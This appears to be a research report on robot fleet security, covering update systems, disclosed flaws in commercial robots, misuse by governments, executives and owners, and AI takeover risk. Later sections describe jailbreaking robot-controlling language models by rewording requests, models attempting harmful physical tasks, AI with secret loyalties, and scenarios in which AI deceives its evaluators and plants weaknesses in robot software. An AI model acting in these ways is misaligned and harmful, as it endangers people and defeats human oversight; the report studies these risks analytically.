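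Figure's Helix 02 software accepts sentences such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and a planning network turns them into goals for the rest of the system. A harmful instruction doesn't alter any files, so signatures and secure boot don't block it. The robot's AI has to work out who is speaking and whether to obey. As AI models get better at following unfamiliar instructions, people will be able to make robots do more through instructions alone.

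### Quick repairs and dependence on one source

Remote updates are valuable because makers often find flaws after selling a machine. Tesla carried out its 2023 recall by remote update, so owners did not have to take their cars to a garage. If owners had to install every repair by hand, many would do it late or never, and attackers could keep using flaws that the maker already knew how to fix.

The same system can deliver a harmful update just as quickly. Muñoz calls it ironic that the mechanism for delivering security repairs can expose an entire fleet to attack. Muñoz recommends installing the same complete set of software on every device, so that the maker knows exactly what each one is running. This makes testing and repair easier, but any flaw the maker misses will be present in every device.

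Depending on the maker for updates is a problem even if nobody attacks. If a robot accepts software only from its maker, nobody else can supply fixes for that software. If the company fails or stops supporting an old model, owners may have working machines with known flaws and no way to fix them. Makers could arrange for another organisation to take over the keys, but owners would then have to trust that organisation too.

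Owners can reduce their dependence on the manufacturer by deciding when to install updates. Boston Dynamics gives them this choice for Spot and Stretch. Stretch can also operate without an internet connection, although Boston Dynamics does not recommend this. A customer who waits a week can see whether an update has caused trouble elsewhere. But if the update repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, the customer's robots stay exposed for that week.

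In its 2024 paper, Boston Dynamics said that Spot's updates raised no concerns about over-the-air services because they did not use a network. In 2025 it introduced over-the-air updates, presenting them as a simpler way for customers to keep their robots current. Loading files by hand is manageable for a few robots but takes much more work for hundreds at different sites, so companies with the largest fleets have the most reason to choose remote updates.

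Staged release also requires a choice about speed. If a maker waits one day after updating the first 1% of its robots and another day after reaching 10%, most of the fleet gets the update two days late. That delay matters little for a routine improvement, but a maker may want to skip the stages for an urgent security repair. If it keeps the ability to do so, anyone who gains control of its update system may be able to skip them too.

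## Security flaws and failed updates made public so far

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone maliciously taking over a whole fleet of robots, but security researchers have several times found flaws that might have allowed this. The largest case involved Shark robot vacuum cleaners. In July 2026 a researcher reported that someone could use a digital certificate copied from one vacuum to send commands to others, and that about 674,000 machines had replied to a test message within a day. That is about 13 times the number of humanoid robots shipped since the start of 2025.

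### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

In April 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that buyers did not know about. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the dogs were without logging in, and could watch live video from those that were online. An intruder could also take full control of a dog if its owner had kept the default password. Makris and Finisterre tested this only on each other's dogs, but found that dogs at universities including MIT and Princeton could have been vulnerable at some point.

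Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the key to a third-party connection service. It shut the service down and said its newer models were unaffected. Makris couldn't tell whether the company had built the access deliberately or had just programmed carelessly.

On 20 September 2025, the same two researchers published a more serious flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new Unitree robot on their Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the robot. The flaw affected both the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids because all Unitree models use software derived from the same original code, according to the flaw's entry in a database run by the US standards agency, NIST (2025).

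Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. Their published demonstration only made a robot restart, so the spread was a prediction. Because Bluetooth usually reaches tens of metres, an infection might move quickly through a laboratory or theme park full of Unitree robots, but it would have trouble getting from one home to the next.

Makris also warned that an intruder could stop a captured robot from installing new software. Unitree could still repair the rest of its fleet remotely, but someone would have to fix the captured robots in person. The researchers had first contacted the company in May, and it stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

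That same month, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics published a study of the G1, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025). It found that the robot kept sending data to outside servers without telling its owner or asking for consent. The study says the data included sound and images, while IEEE Spectrum says only that it could include them. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) add that the robot sent its reports every five minutes. They also call the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other commercial robots may be less secure.

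Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI security agent on the G1. The agent mapped the maker's cloud services and prepared an attack on them. If such an attack succeeded, one captured robot could give an attacker access to the whole fleet, but both papers describe only the preparation. Alias Robotics sells robot security, so it benefits when customers take these risks seriously.

The flaw most relevant to RAND's warning is the weak protection of Unitree's update files. In February 2026, a group called Austin Hackers Anonymous reported that an outsider could alter a file and have a robot accept it as genuine. According to the entry from NIST (2026), the flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree then offered. NIST listed no fix but said there was no publicly known way to install an altered update on a robot without its owner's knowledge.

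An attacker would therefore still have to break into Unitree's update delivery system or trick owners one at a time. But Unitree made more than a quarter of the world's humanoids, and if someone did break into that system, the checks on its robots might not stop a false update.

Unitree handled its next major case much better. On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, the research and teaching version of the humanoid. Either could give an intruder full control of the computer that moves the robot. One required access to the robot's local network. The other started over Bluetooth and relied on a Unitree cloud service that gave out a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme warned that an intruder could turn off collision detection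 on a machine that weighs about 40 kg.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service before Laflamme published. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company paid $5,000 for the two flaws and that Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. The cloud fix broke the published Bluetooth attack for every G1 at once, but the faults in the robot's own software remained. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released new software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it. Laflamme said the attack could spread between robots, but tested this with only two robots in one room.

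Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented more flaws, in Unitree's Bluetooth, radio and cloud connections, at the 2025 congress of the German hacker association CCC. NIST (2026) lists a separate flaw in the Go2 that lets someone on the same network run programs on the robot without logging in. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes another Go2 flaw, published in October, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. OffSeq did not know of anyone exploiting it.

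### Why Unitree appears so often

Unitree's list of known flaws is long partly because its robots get more scrutiny. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on the company because its robots are available and affordable. AgiBot has built more humanoids, but none of these cases involves one of them. That is no reason to think AgiBot's robots are safer unless outsiders study them as closely.

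*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, finds that security differs sharply between makers and that serious flaws have affected Unitree's entire fleet.

Expensive robots have flaws too. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes three flaws in the robot. The worst could let an attacker impersonate the operator's control tablet and take over the robot. In July 2026, INCIBE (2026) published three more, which an attacker could use only from the robot's local network. One could lock out the real operator. INCIBE knew of no fix for any of the six flaws when it published them.

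### Vacuum cleaners and garden robots

Many household robots receive their commands through the maker's online service. In 2026 researchers found three such services that did not properly limit who could reach which machine.

| Robots | Finder and date | Machines within reach | What the finder showed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuums | Sammy Azdoufal, February | About 7,000 in 24 countries | Live data from thousands of vacuums, including a journalist's | Server changes, incomplete at first |
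| Yarbo garden robots | Andreas Makris, May | About 6,000 or over 11,000, depending on the source | Control of a mower in New York State from Germany | Remote access closed, then separate credentials for each robot |
| Shark vacuums | "tokay0", July | About 674,000 replied in one region | Control of a second vacuum that the researcher had bought | Server change on 20 July |

**DJI Romo.** Azdoufal, a software engineer, only wanted to steer a new robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to study how the vacuum exchanged data with DJI's servers, and the servers then treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums. This gave Azdoufal access to their cameras, microphones and floor plans.

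DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the problem itself in late January and saw no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI said it had fixed the flaw, but shortly afterward Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still accessible because the first repair had not reached all the servers. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reported that DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of the discoveries. The Romo holds several security certifications, but if it already had them in January, they did not prevent this flaw.

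The Yarbo case involved more physical danger. Makris, who was in Germany, took control of a mower in New York State that weighed about 90 kg while Sean Hollister, a journalist for The Verge, lay in its path. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) says that the mower nearly ran over Hollister, but Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo remove robot lawn mower backdoor*, says that it ran over him.

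All of Yarbo's robots had the same administrator password, so access to one effectively meant access to them all, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). An intruder could re-arm a mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop. Owners could not protect themselves by changing the password, because ordinary updates reportedly restored the old one (TechRadar, *Attack of the AI lawnmowers*). The hidden remote access also survived a factory reset, according to the entry from GCVE (2026), another flaw database.

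Makris contacted the company on 12 April and published on 7 May, according to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026). Yarbo (2026) accepted the main findings, temporarily closed the remote connections and reset the passwords. It also had to ask owners who kept their robots offline to reconnect them briefly, because the repair would arrive over the internet. Yarbo at first planned to keep remote access with better protection, but later promised Hollister that it would remove the access and let owners decide whether to install it. In a second round of repairs, Yarbo replaced the shared credentials with a separate set for each robot.

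Fox News puts the number of robots at about 6,000, while TechRadar reports that Makris mapped more than 11,000.

**Shark.** Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that an attacker first had to take one vacuum apart. The attacker could then work remotely, but only within one region of Amazon's cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that the researcher took control only of vacuums they had bought. The other 674,000 vacuums replied to a message, and some might have resisted a real attack.

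The researcher reported the flaw privately on 1 March. SharkNinja, the maker, promised to repair it by 10 July but missed that date. The researcher made the flaw public in mid-July, and the company repaired it about a week later. Owners did not have to install anything, because the fault was in the permissions on the company's servers, but the company still took more than four months to repair it.

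### Cars, buses and drones

In the best-known vehicle case, from July 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a mobile network to interfere remotely with a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* journalist was driving it on a highway, and the car lost speed in traffic. The journalist knew they would attack but not what they would do. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners USB sticks with corrected software. An owner or dealer had to install the fix in each vehicle, whereas Tesla delivered its 2023 fix remotely.

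In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport around Oslo, tested what a bus maker could do with its ordinary access to its vehicles. It ran the tests underground, where outside signals could not interfere, on a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and this access extended to control of the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates.

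Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused this access, which was a normal part of the company's update service. The result would probably be similar for many other vehicles with remote updates, whatever country they come from. Ruter could also cut the connection by removing the bus's SIM card, but the bus would then stop receiving useful updates.

In 2020 the security firms Synacktiv and GRIMM found that an app for flying DJI drones could force updates onto users' phones without going through Google's app store, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *DJI Mavic Series*. The risk was mainly to the phones. DJI said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited this and that it updated its government models only offline. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, a 2023 paper by Schiller and colleagues, described 16 flaws in DJI drones, some of which could crash a drone in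 flight. DJI fixed them before publication.

### Faulty and malicious updates

Makers have also disabled their own machines by accident. In November 2023 the electric carmaker Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificates, and the screens in some cars stopped working. Because Rivian was releasing the update in stages, it could cancel the rest. In October 2025 Jeep sent an update to some hybrid Wranglers, and several then lost power while people were driving them. Jeep withdrew the update and sent a correction. An attacker who caused the same fault in thousands of moving cars at once could do much more harm.

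No robot maker has yet had a failure as large as the biggest ones in ordinary computing. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start properly, so they could not receive a correction over the network and technicians had to repair them by hand. Six days later, about 97% of the affected systems were working again.

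A fleet of robots could take longer to recover, because the machines may be in homes, fields or locked plant rooms, and few people know how to repair them. Automatically restoring the previous software, as Spot does, would help only if the robot detected that the new software had failed.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, but it did not do the same for small data files like the one that failed. Robot makers could repeat this mistake if they treat neural-network weights as routine data, even though new weights change how a robot moves.

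Attackers can corrupt an update before its maker signs it, as happened at SolarWinds. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence broke into the company's software-building system, and from March 2020 SolarWinds unknowingly signed and distributed updates containing their code. About 18,000 customers installed one, but the hackers then broke into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Nobody discovered the operation until December.

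An attack on robots could also have few victims. Someone who controlled a maker's updates could send hidden code to every machine and use it only in a few valuable places, such as power facilities. Most owners would notice nothing, even during a staged release. The earlier attack required much more skill than any of the vacuum cases, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do.

### Confirmed attacks on robots

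Strangers have taken over individual household robots. In 2024 people in several American cities found that intruders were controlling their Ecovacs vacuums, and some heard racist abuse through the speakers. Ecovacs blamed passwords that the intruders had obtained elsewhere, although researchers had found security flaws in its vacuums. The attacks involved a small number of machines.

Mayoral-Vilches quotes Surve and colleagues as finding no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids. After Laflamme's disclosure in August 2026, the security company Rescana issued an alert about "active exploitation", but wrote in it that only independent researchers had used the flaws. Modern Robotics reports no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw.

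This is only moderately reassuring. An intruder who only watches through a robot's cameras may leave no sign the owner would notice, and a maker that discovers a break-in has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Attackers have also been able to get most of what a fleet of vacuums offers more easily from computers and phones, but that could change as robots become more capable.

A database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026 gives a broader picture than individual cases. The group, which has links to the DEF CON hacker conference, collected public reports of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics gives these results from its first analysis:

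| Finding | Number of records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws open to attack over a network, with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with a confirmed repair | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could have serious physical effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The first figure combines attackers on another continent with attackers in the next room, but only the distant attackers could easily reach a fleet spread across many homes. The last figure is the group's own judgement. The database also counts flaws rather than affected machines, so a flaw in a rare laboratory robot counts as much as a flaw shared by a million vacuums.

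Only about half of the robot flaws had a confirmed repair, compared with 90% of those in AI software. The true share could be higher, since some makers may have repaired flaws without announcing it. But owners who cannot find out whether a flaw still exists have no good way to decide whether to keep the robot connected.

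## Misuse by governments, insiders and criminals

A person can gain control of a robot by making it, working for its maker, breaking into it or owning it. The route largely determines how many robots the person can control and which protections apply. Update security, for example, does not stop an owner from telling a robot to hurt someone.

Vermeer and colleagues sort the danger by who wants to do harm and how much harm they might do. Their table, with the entries shortened, looks like this:

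| Who | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary states | Threats to leaders, officials and their families | Continuing campaign | Insurgency | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Threats to opposing groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

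The table describes people who have AGI to direct the robots, so much of it does not apply to attackers today. It gives no probabilities and does not estimate how many robots each kind of harm would require. Vermeer and colleagues leave out robots that a hostile country builds and sends to war, because they are concerned with robots already inside the country under attack. The table has no separate row for a country's own government, a robot company's executives or a robot's owner, all of whom can control robots without hijacking them.

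### Makers and their governments

A maker could misuse its robots through its normal update service. Vermeer and colleagues worry that if Chinese companies became the main suppliers of robots to the United States, China could use the machines for spying, sabotage, physical threats and new kinds of cyberattack. This could happen even if the companies were unwilling, since a government can order a company to cooperate. Ruter's bus tests in Norway showed how much a maker can do with ordinary maintenance access.

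Few humanoids could be used this way at present, because Chinese companies still sell most of theirs in China. Chinese robot vacuum cleaners are far more common abroad, but they are much less capable.

Losing robot sales would not be enough to deter a government from sabotaging foreign customers, because the trade is too small. A common objection is that a supplier could do this only once, since nobody would buy from it again. But the robot exports listed in China's customs data brought in about 11.3 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, or less than $7 billion a year at that rate, while China's total exports of goods exceed $3.5 trillion. The main deterrent is that customers might also stop buying Chinese cars, phones and network equipment.

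That is a strong reason to hold back in peacetime, but it would be much weaker in a war, when most of the trade might already have stopped. The objection also applies mainly to recognisable sabotage. Spying can go unnoticed for years, and a damaging update can look like a mistake, since makers have accidentally disabled their own machines. A government could also threaten to switch machines off without doing it, although even a threat would drive some customers away. Suspicion alone can drive customers away too. In December 2025, the US government declared foreign-made drones a security risk.

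The same reasoning applies to suppliers from any country. A government that buys American robots has to trust American companies and the government that regulates them.

### Coups without soldiers

A government, or part of one, could also turn machines against its own citizens. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

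Needing accomplices is a strong check because each additional person might report the plot. If each person has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is about 14% with three people (1 − 0.95³) and over 99% with 100. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, so the true figures would differ, but the risk of exposure still grows with the size of the plot.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described how a minority of an army can carry out a successful coup. He drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and therefore side with whoever they expect to win. If they believe that the rest of the army supports a coup, they will go along with it, even if most of them privately oppose it. Popular support still matters afterwards. In Davidson's example, discontent with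 military rule in Ghana was so widespread that the country returned to a more democratic government.

Machines that could fully replace soldiers would remove the need to persuade soldiers, and machines that could replace workers would make strikes less effective. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar distinguish two ways in which such machines could serve a plot:

- An AI system has a **singular loyalty** if it reliably obeys one person or a small group. The arrangement can be open and even legal. A head of state who commands the armed forces could insist that military robots follow the head of state's orders, for example, and nobody might specify what the robots should do if those orders are illegal.
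- An AI system has a **secret loyalty** if it appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. An executive at an AI company could have this loyalty built into one model, which would then help to build it into later ones. By the time an army tested its robots, the loyalty might be several generations old and very hard to find.

Davidson suggested that controlling 10% of the robots might be enough for a plotter if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule that robots should stay out of political disputes could therefore help whoever controlled the few that did not follow it, even though the rule seems cautious.

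Robots could in principle be a stronger check on illegal orders than soldiers, because a designer could make every robot refuse them, whereas soldiers sometimes obey out of fear or ambition. Forethought recommends designing military AI to follow the law, buying it from several independent suppliers and ensuring that nobody can command enough of it to stage a coup. But in a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires. A robot would then have to decide whose orders were valid, and commanders may not want weapons that make such decisions.

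All of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems that existed when the report came out in April 2025. The report noted that researchers could train models to deceive their users, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover.

### From military robots to civilian ones

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes four routes to a military coup, three of which require armed forces to have already adopted autonomous weapons. Civilian fleets are a poor substitute because the robots have no weapons or armour, and walking models have short battery lives. The US armed forces, with about 1.3 million people on active duty, would also heavily outnumber all the world's humanoids. Hijacked robots could not easily create the impression that Singh's account depends on, because a soldier who sees a hijacked shop robot has no reason to think that the army has changed sides.

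The argument about workers applies better to civilian robots. If robots ran warehouses, power stations and transport, a government that controlled them could keep the country working through a general strike. That would take millions of capable machines, already installed for commercial reasons.

The remaining route in *AI-Enabled Coups* does start with civilian machines. A company with many factories and general-purpose robots could turn them to making weapons. Building an army has always taken many people and a long time, which makes it hard to hide. Automated factories could reduce the number of people who would have to know. For now, robot production still depends on scarce gearboxes and many outside suppliers, so outsiders could probably notice a rapid expansion. They might find it harder to notice existing factories switching to weapons.

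### Executives and employees

On Tesla's quarterly earnings call on 22 October 2025, Elon Musk asked investors to approve a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion in shares, which would also increase his voting power. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk Wants $1 Trillion to Build Tesla’s Robot Army*, he said his main concern was whether he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" if he built an "enormous robot army". He said he wanted "a strong influence" over it, though not control.

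Electrek (2025) replied that Musk had corrected himself mid-thought, replacing "control" with "strong influence", and that "control" was probably the more honest word. It also contrasted the remarks with his earlier warnings about AI, when he said he wanted to be involved to keep it safe. Electrek was guessing at his motives. Musk also told investors that he should not have so many votes that he "can't be fired if I go insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025). On the same call, he attacked the advisory firms that had recommended shareholders vote against his pay plan. Shareholders approved the plan in November.

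Musk and his critics both worry that the wrong person might end up in charge of the robots, but they disagree about who that person is. Shareholder votes are a slow remedy. Removing a chief executive takes days at least, while Waymo apparently updated its whole fleet in less than a day. In the meantime, protection depends on whether the staff who build, approve and sign software would refuse an improper order, and whether the company's systems prevent a few of them from releasing an update without the others.

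Tesla had too few humanoid robots to form an army in any practical sense, but it can already remotely change the software in its far larger fleet of cars.

A company can limit the harm any one junior employee can do by dividing up its signing keys and having colleagues review changes. Forethought considers senior executives the greatest insider threat to AI companies because they may be able to override such safeguards. It therefore recommends security that holds even against a company's own leaders, along with outside auditors who can examine a model, its training data and its training code. Robot makers could adopt the same practice for their control models, since auditors would have much less evidence if they saw only the finished network.

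### Outside intruders

An intruder must first gain access to the robots, and security researchers have already disclosed flaws that exposed whole fleets. Vermeer and colleagues expect criminals to value robots mainly for letting them commit crimes with less risk of injury or arrest. If AGI made hijacking easy, some people might sell it as a service to customers with no technical skill.

Anyone planning a single crime already has cheaper and more reliable means. A violent person does not need a robot to attack someone, and a stalker can use a phone or a tracking tag. A hijacked robot may also leave records on its maker's servers. This is a good objection to much of the bottom row of the table. It may also help explain why the known attacks on household robots have been small-scale spying and harassment.

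That objection is weaker when an attacker wants to act in many places at once. Such an attack would normally require many accomplices, any of whom might talk or back out. With robots, one security flaw could give a single attacker control of thousands of machines, and AI could steer them all.

An attack on that scale would also be easy to notice. A maker could shut down the online service that carries the commands, as Yarbo did when it closed remote access to its garden robots, and owners could switch off the machines they could safely reach. The intruder would have to do the damage before that happened or keep the maker out. A maker or government with lawful access has more time to prepare and controls the service that would deliver the repair.

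### Owners and robots that refuse

A lawful owner can misuse a robot without defeating any security. If the robot's AI understands ordinary language, the owner can ask it to do something harmful, and the remaining protection in the software is the AI's refusal. Chatbot makers train their models to refuse such requests, and several experiments have tested whether this training still works when the models control robots.

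In 2024, a team led by University of Pennsylvania researchers built RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model repeatedly rewrote a harmful request until another model, controlling a robot, accepted it. Within days, it had a 100% success rate on Unitree's Go2 robot dog, a wheeled Jackal robot and a self-driving car simulator, according to Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*. The models tested are now several generations old.

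*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), an article published by the Oxford Martin School, describes similar results. Robots easily rejected openly malicious commands but carried out hazardous ones after the researchers reworded them. The article gives no success rates, and the tests may not be new. It followed *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* paper that Barez co-authored. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes the experiments behind that paper as research the paper cites. Barez's examples therefore probably add little independent evidence to the 2024 results.

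The main contribution of Robey and colleagues is to explain why a robot has to judge its surroundings as well as the words of a request. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous whoever asks, but a robot makes much the same movement when it pours hot water into a mug as when it pours it onto someone's hand. They recommend explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that covers safe and unsafe actions.

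Newer tests suggest that nobody needs to trick the models. In RoboHarm, which the evaluation group Robocurve published on 18 September 2026, testers put three AI models in control of a real two-armed robot and gave them five plainly dangerous tasks, one of which used a doll in place of a child. They ran each task 20 times with each model. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reported that the testers used no special technique to get round the models' safety training.

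OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 2 of its 100 trials, attempted the harm in 97 and completed it in 60. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% and completed 34%, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026). MolmoAct2, an open-source robot control model, never refused but completed only 6%. Of the 22 refusals, 20 came from one model on one task (Popular AI, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 therefore seems to have refused one task every time and never refused the other four, which looks more like sensitivity to a particular request than general caution.

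A follow-up, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), tested seven models on the same tasks in written conversation and in simulation, and six of those models on the real robot. It found that refusals in conversation did not carry over to robot control.

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a cheap robot arm in three household tasks that would endanger a child or a pet. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials without refusing, and completed it in four. Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It said no all 15 times, and it raised no objection to 15 harmless instructions.

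The model could recognise the danger, but at each step the control software prompted it only for the next movement towards the user's goal. In 464 steps, the model's notes mentioned the possible harm three times, always at the first step of a trial, and then returned to the movement. The model could stop early only by using an option meant for goals that could not be achieved, and it did so only when it had trouble handling an object.

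With no refusals in 15 trials, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. Grover tested one model on one robot and did not run the safety question as part of a live system. Asking the question directly also makes a cautious answer more likely. Still, the difference between 0 and 15 refusals is too large to be chance, and asking a single question before the robot moves is a simple measure that makers could test on a larger scale.

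A check like this is useful against a careless or malicious owner, or a stranger who can talk to the robot, but it does little to stop anyone who can replace the software, because they can remove the check or install a model that never refuses.

Owners could also use robots to abuse people at home. A study from Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London examined how language models for robots behave when they know a person's gender, nationality or religion (Lindahl, 2025). Every model tested discriminated and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The researchers called for independent safety certification, as in aviation and medicine.

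The law does not clearly settle who is responsible if an AI robot injures someone. Barez says it could be the person who gave the command, the company that made the body or the company that trained the model, and that nobody has yet tested existing product liability laws in such cases. Barez expects companies to favour speed over safety until regulators assign responsibility. Barez also wants protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and areas around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

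### Clumsiness as a protection

Robots are still bad at many tasks a malicious person might give them. In 11 of Grover's 15 trials, the arm failed to complete the harmful task. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes an official test of GPT-6 Astra on real robots that was abandoned because the model repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. In the trials that were kept, the model seemed better at understanding tasks than at carrying them out safely. Anthropic reports that models' direct control of robot bodies is improving much less consistently than their ability to direct a pretrained controller.

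Robots' limited abilities restrict misuse today, but robot companies are working to remove that limit. In RoboHarm, GPT-6 Astra completed ten times as many harmful tasks as MolmoAct2 with the same arms, mainly because it was more capable. An update that made a household robot better at cooking would probably also make it better at harming someone with a knife.

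## What robots would add to the risk of an AI takeover

In an AI takeover, unlike in human misuse of robots, AI systems would choose the harm, and they might be able to win without any robots. A large installed base of robots therefore matters to the extent that it would raise the risk above what the same AI systems would pose without it. That depends mainly on how capable the AI is. Robots would add most to the danger from an AI that can break into machines but still needs people for physical work, and little to the danger from one that could already control enough people.

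The LessWrong post *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* reports finding "scarcely anything" in a search for discussions of how much robots would add to the risk of a takeover by artificial superintelligence (ASI). It gives intuitions on both sides. Widespread robots would give a superintelligent AI bodies to act through and help it secure its data centres. But if the AI had many other ways to win, robots might add a negligible amount of risk.

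The chance of an AI takeover is the chance that AI systems attempt one multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and robots could raise either. As an invented example, suppose the chances are 30% and 50%, for a total of 15%. If robots raised the chance of success to 60%, the total would be 18%. If they also raised the chance of an attempt to 40%, it would be 24%. But if the chance of an attempt stayed at 30% and 95% of attempts would succeed without robots, robots that guaranteed success would raise the total only from 28.5% to 30%. There appear to be no published estimates of how much robots would add to the risk. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Shulman put the overall chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, but he did not estimate how much of it depended on robots.

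### Force, labour and a head start

Writers on AI takeover describe three roles for robots: supplying physical force, replacing the human labour that AI depends on, and giving an AI-run economy a head start.

Shulman described how an automated army could change sides without warning. AI systems would first take over the computers on which people train and monitor them. The systems would keep producing good work, so people would believe they were safe and keep building. Rival countries, afraid of falling behind, would automate their industry and armed forces. Eventually the army would disobey an order. Civilian robots matter in this account too, because AI would already be running the factories.

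Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI control of every robot. Shulman answered that AI systems would by then have designed the robots' software and could have left weaknesses in all of it. In that case, dividing control among several companies would give little protection. Requiring signed software would not help much either, because each maker would unknowingly sign the flawed software.

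This scenario requires a great deal of successful deception. Shulman thought that plotting AI systems would be in a harder position than any human conspirators in history, because they would have to keep satisfying their evaluators, even when asked for plans to suppress a robot rebellion.

**Labour.** In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI could rule the world without robots by making people work for it, and would need a robot workforce only if it wanted to rule a world without people. Turchin expects humanoids in that workforce to operate machinery designed for people rather than serve as weapons.

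According to The Sociable, a RAND study of human extinction found that an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, access to key machines that computers control, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Michael Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's robot paper, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* why such requirements would be hard to meet. A large base of capable robots would make it easier for an AI to gain access to machines and survive without maintainers.

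**Head start.** The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that superintelligent AI would at some point be limited by its inability to act directly on the physical world. He expected it to invest heavily in robotics, convert car factories and create a robot economy within months.

Robots already in use would let an AI attempting a takeover skip the early stages of building up a robot workforce. Starting with 5 million capable robots instead of 50,000 would save between six and seven doublings. This head start matters more if robots multiply slowly. It would save more than six years if their number doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month.

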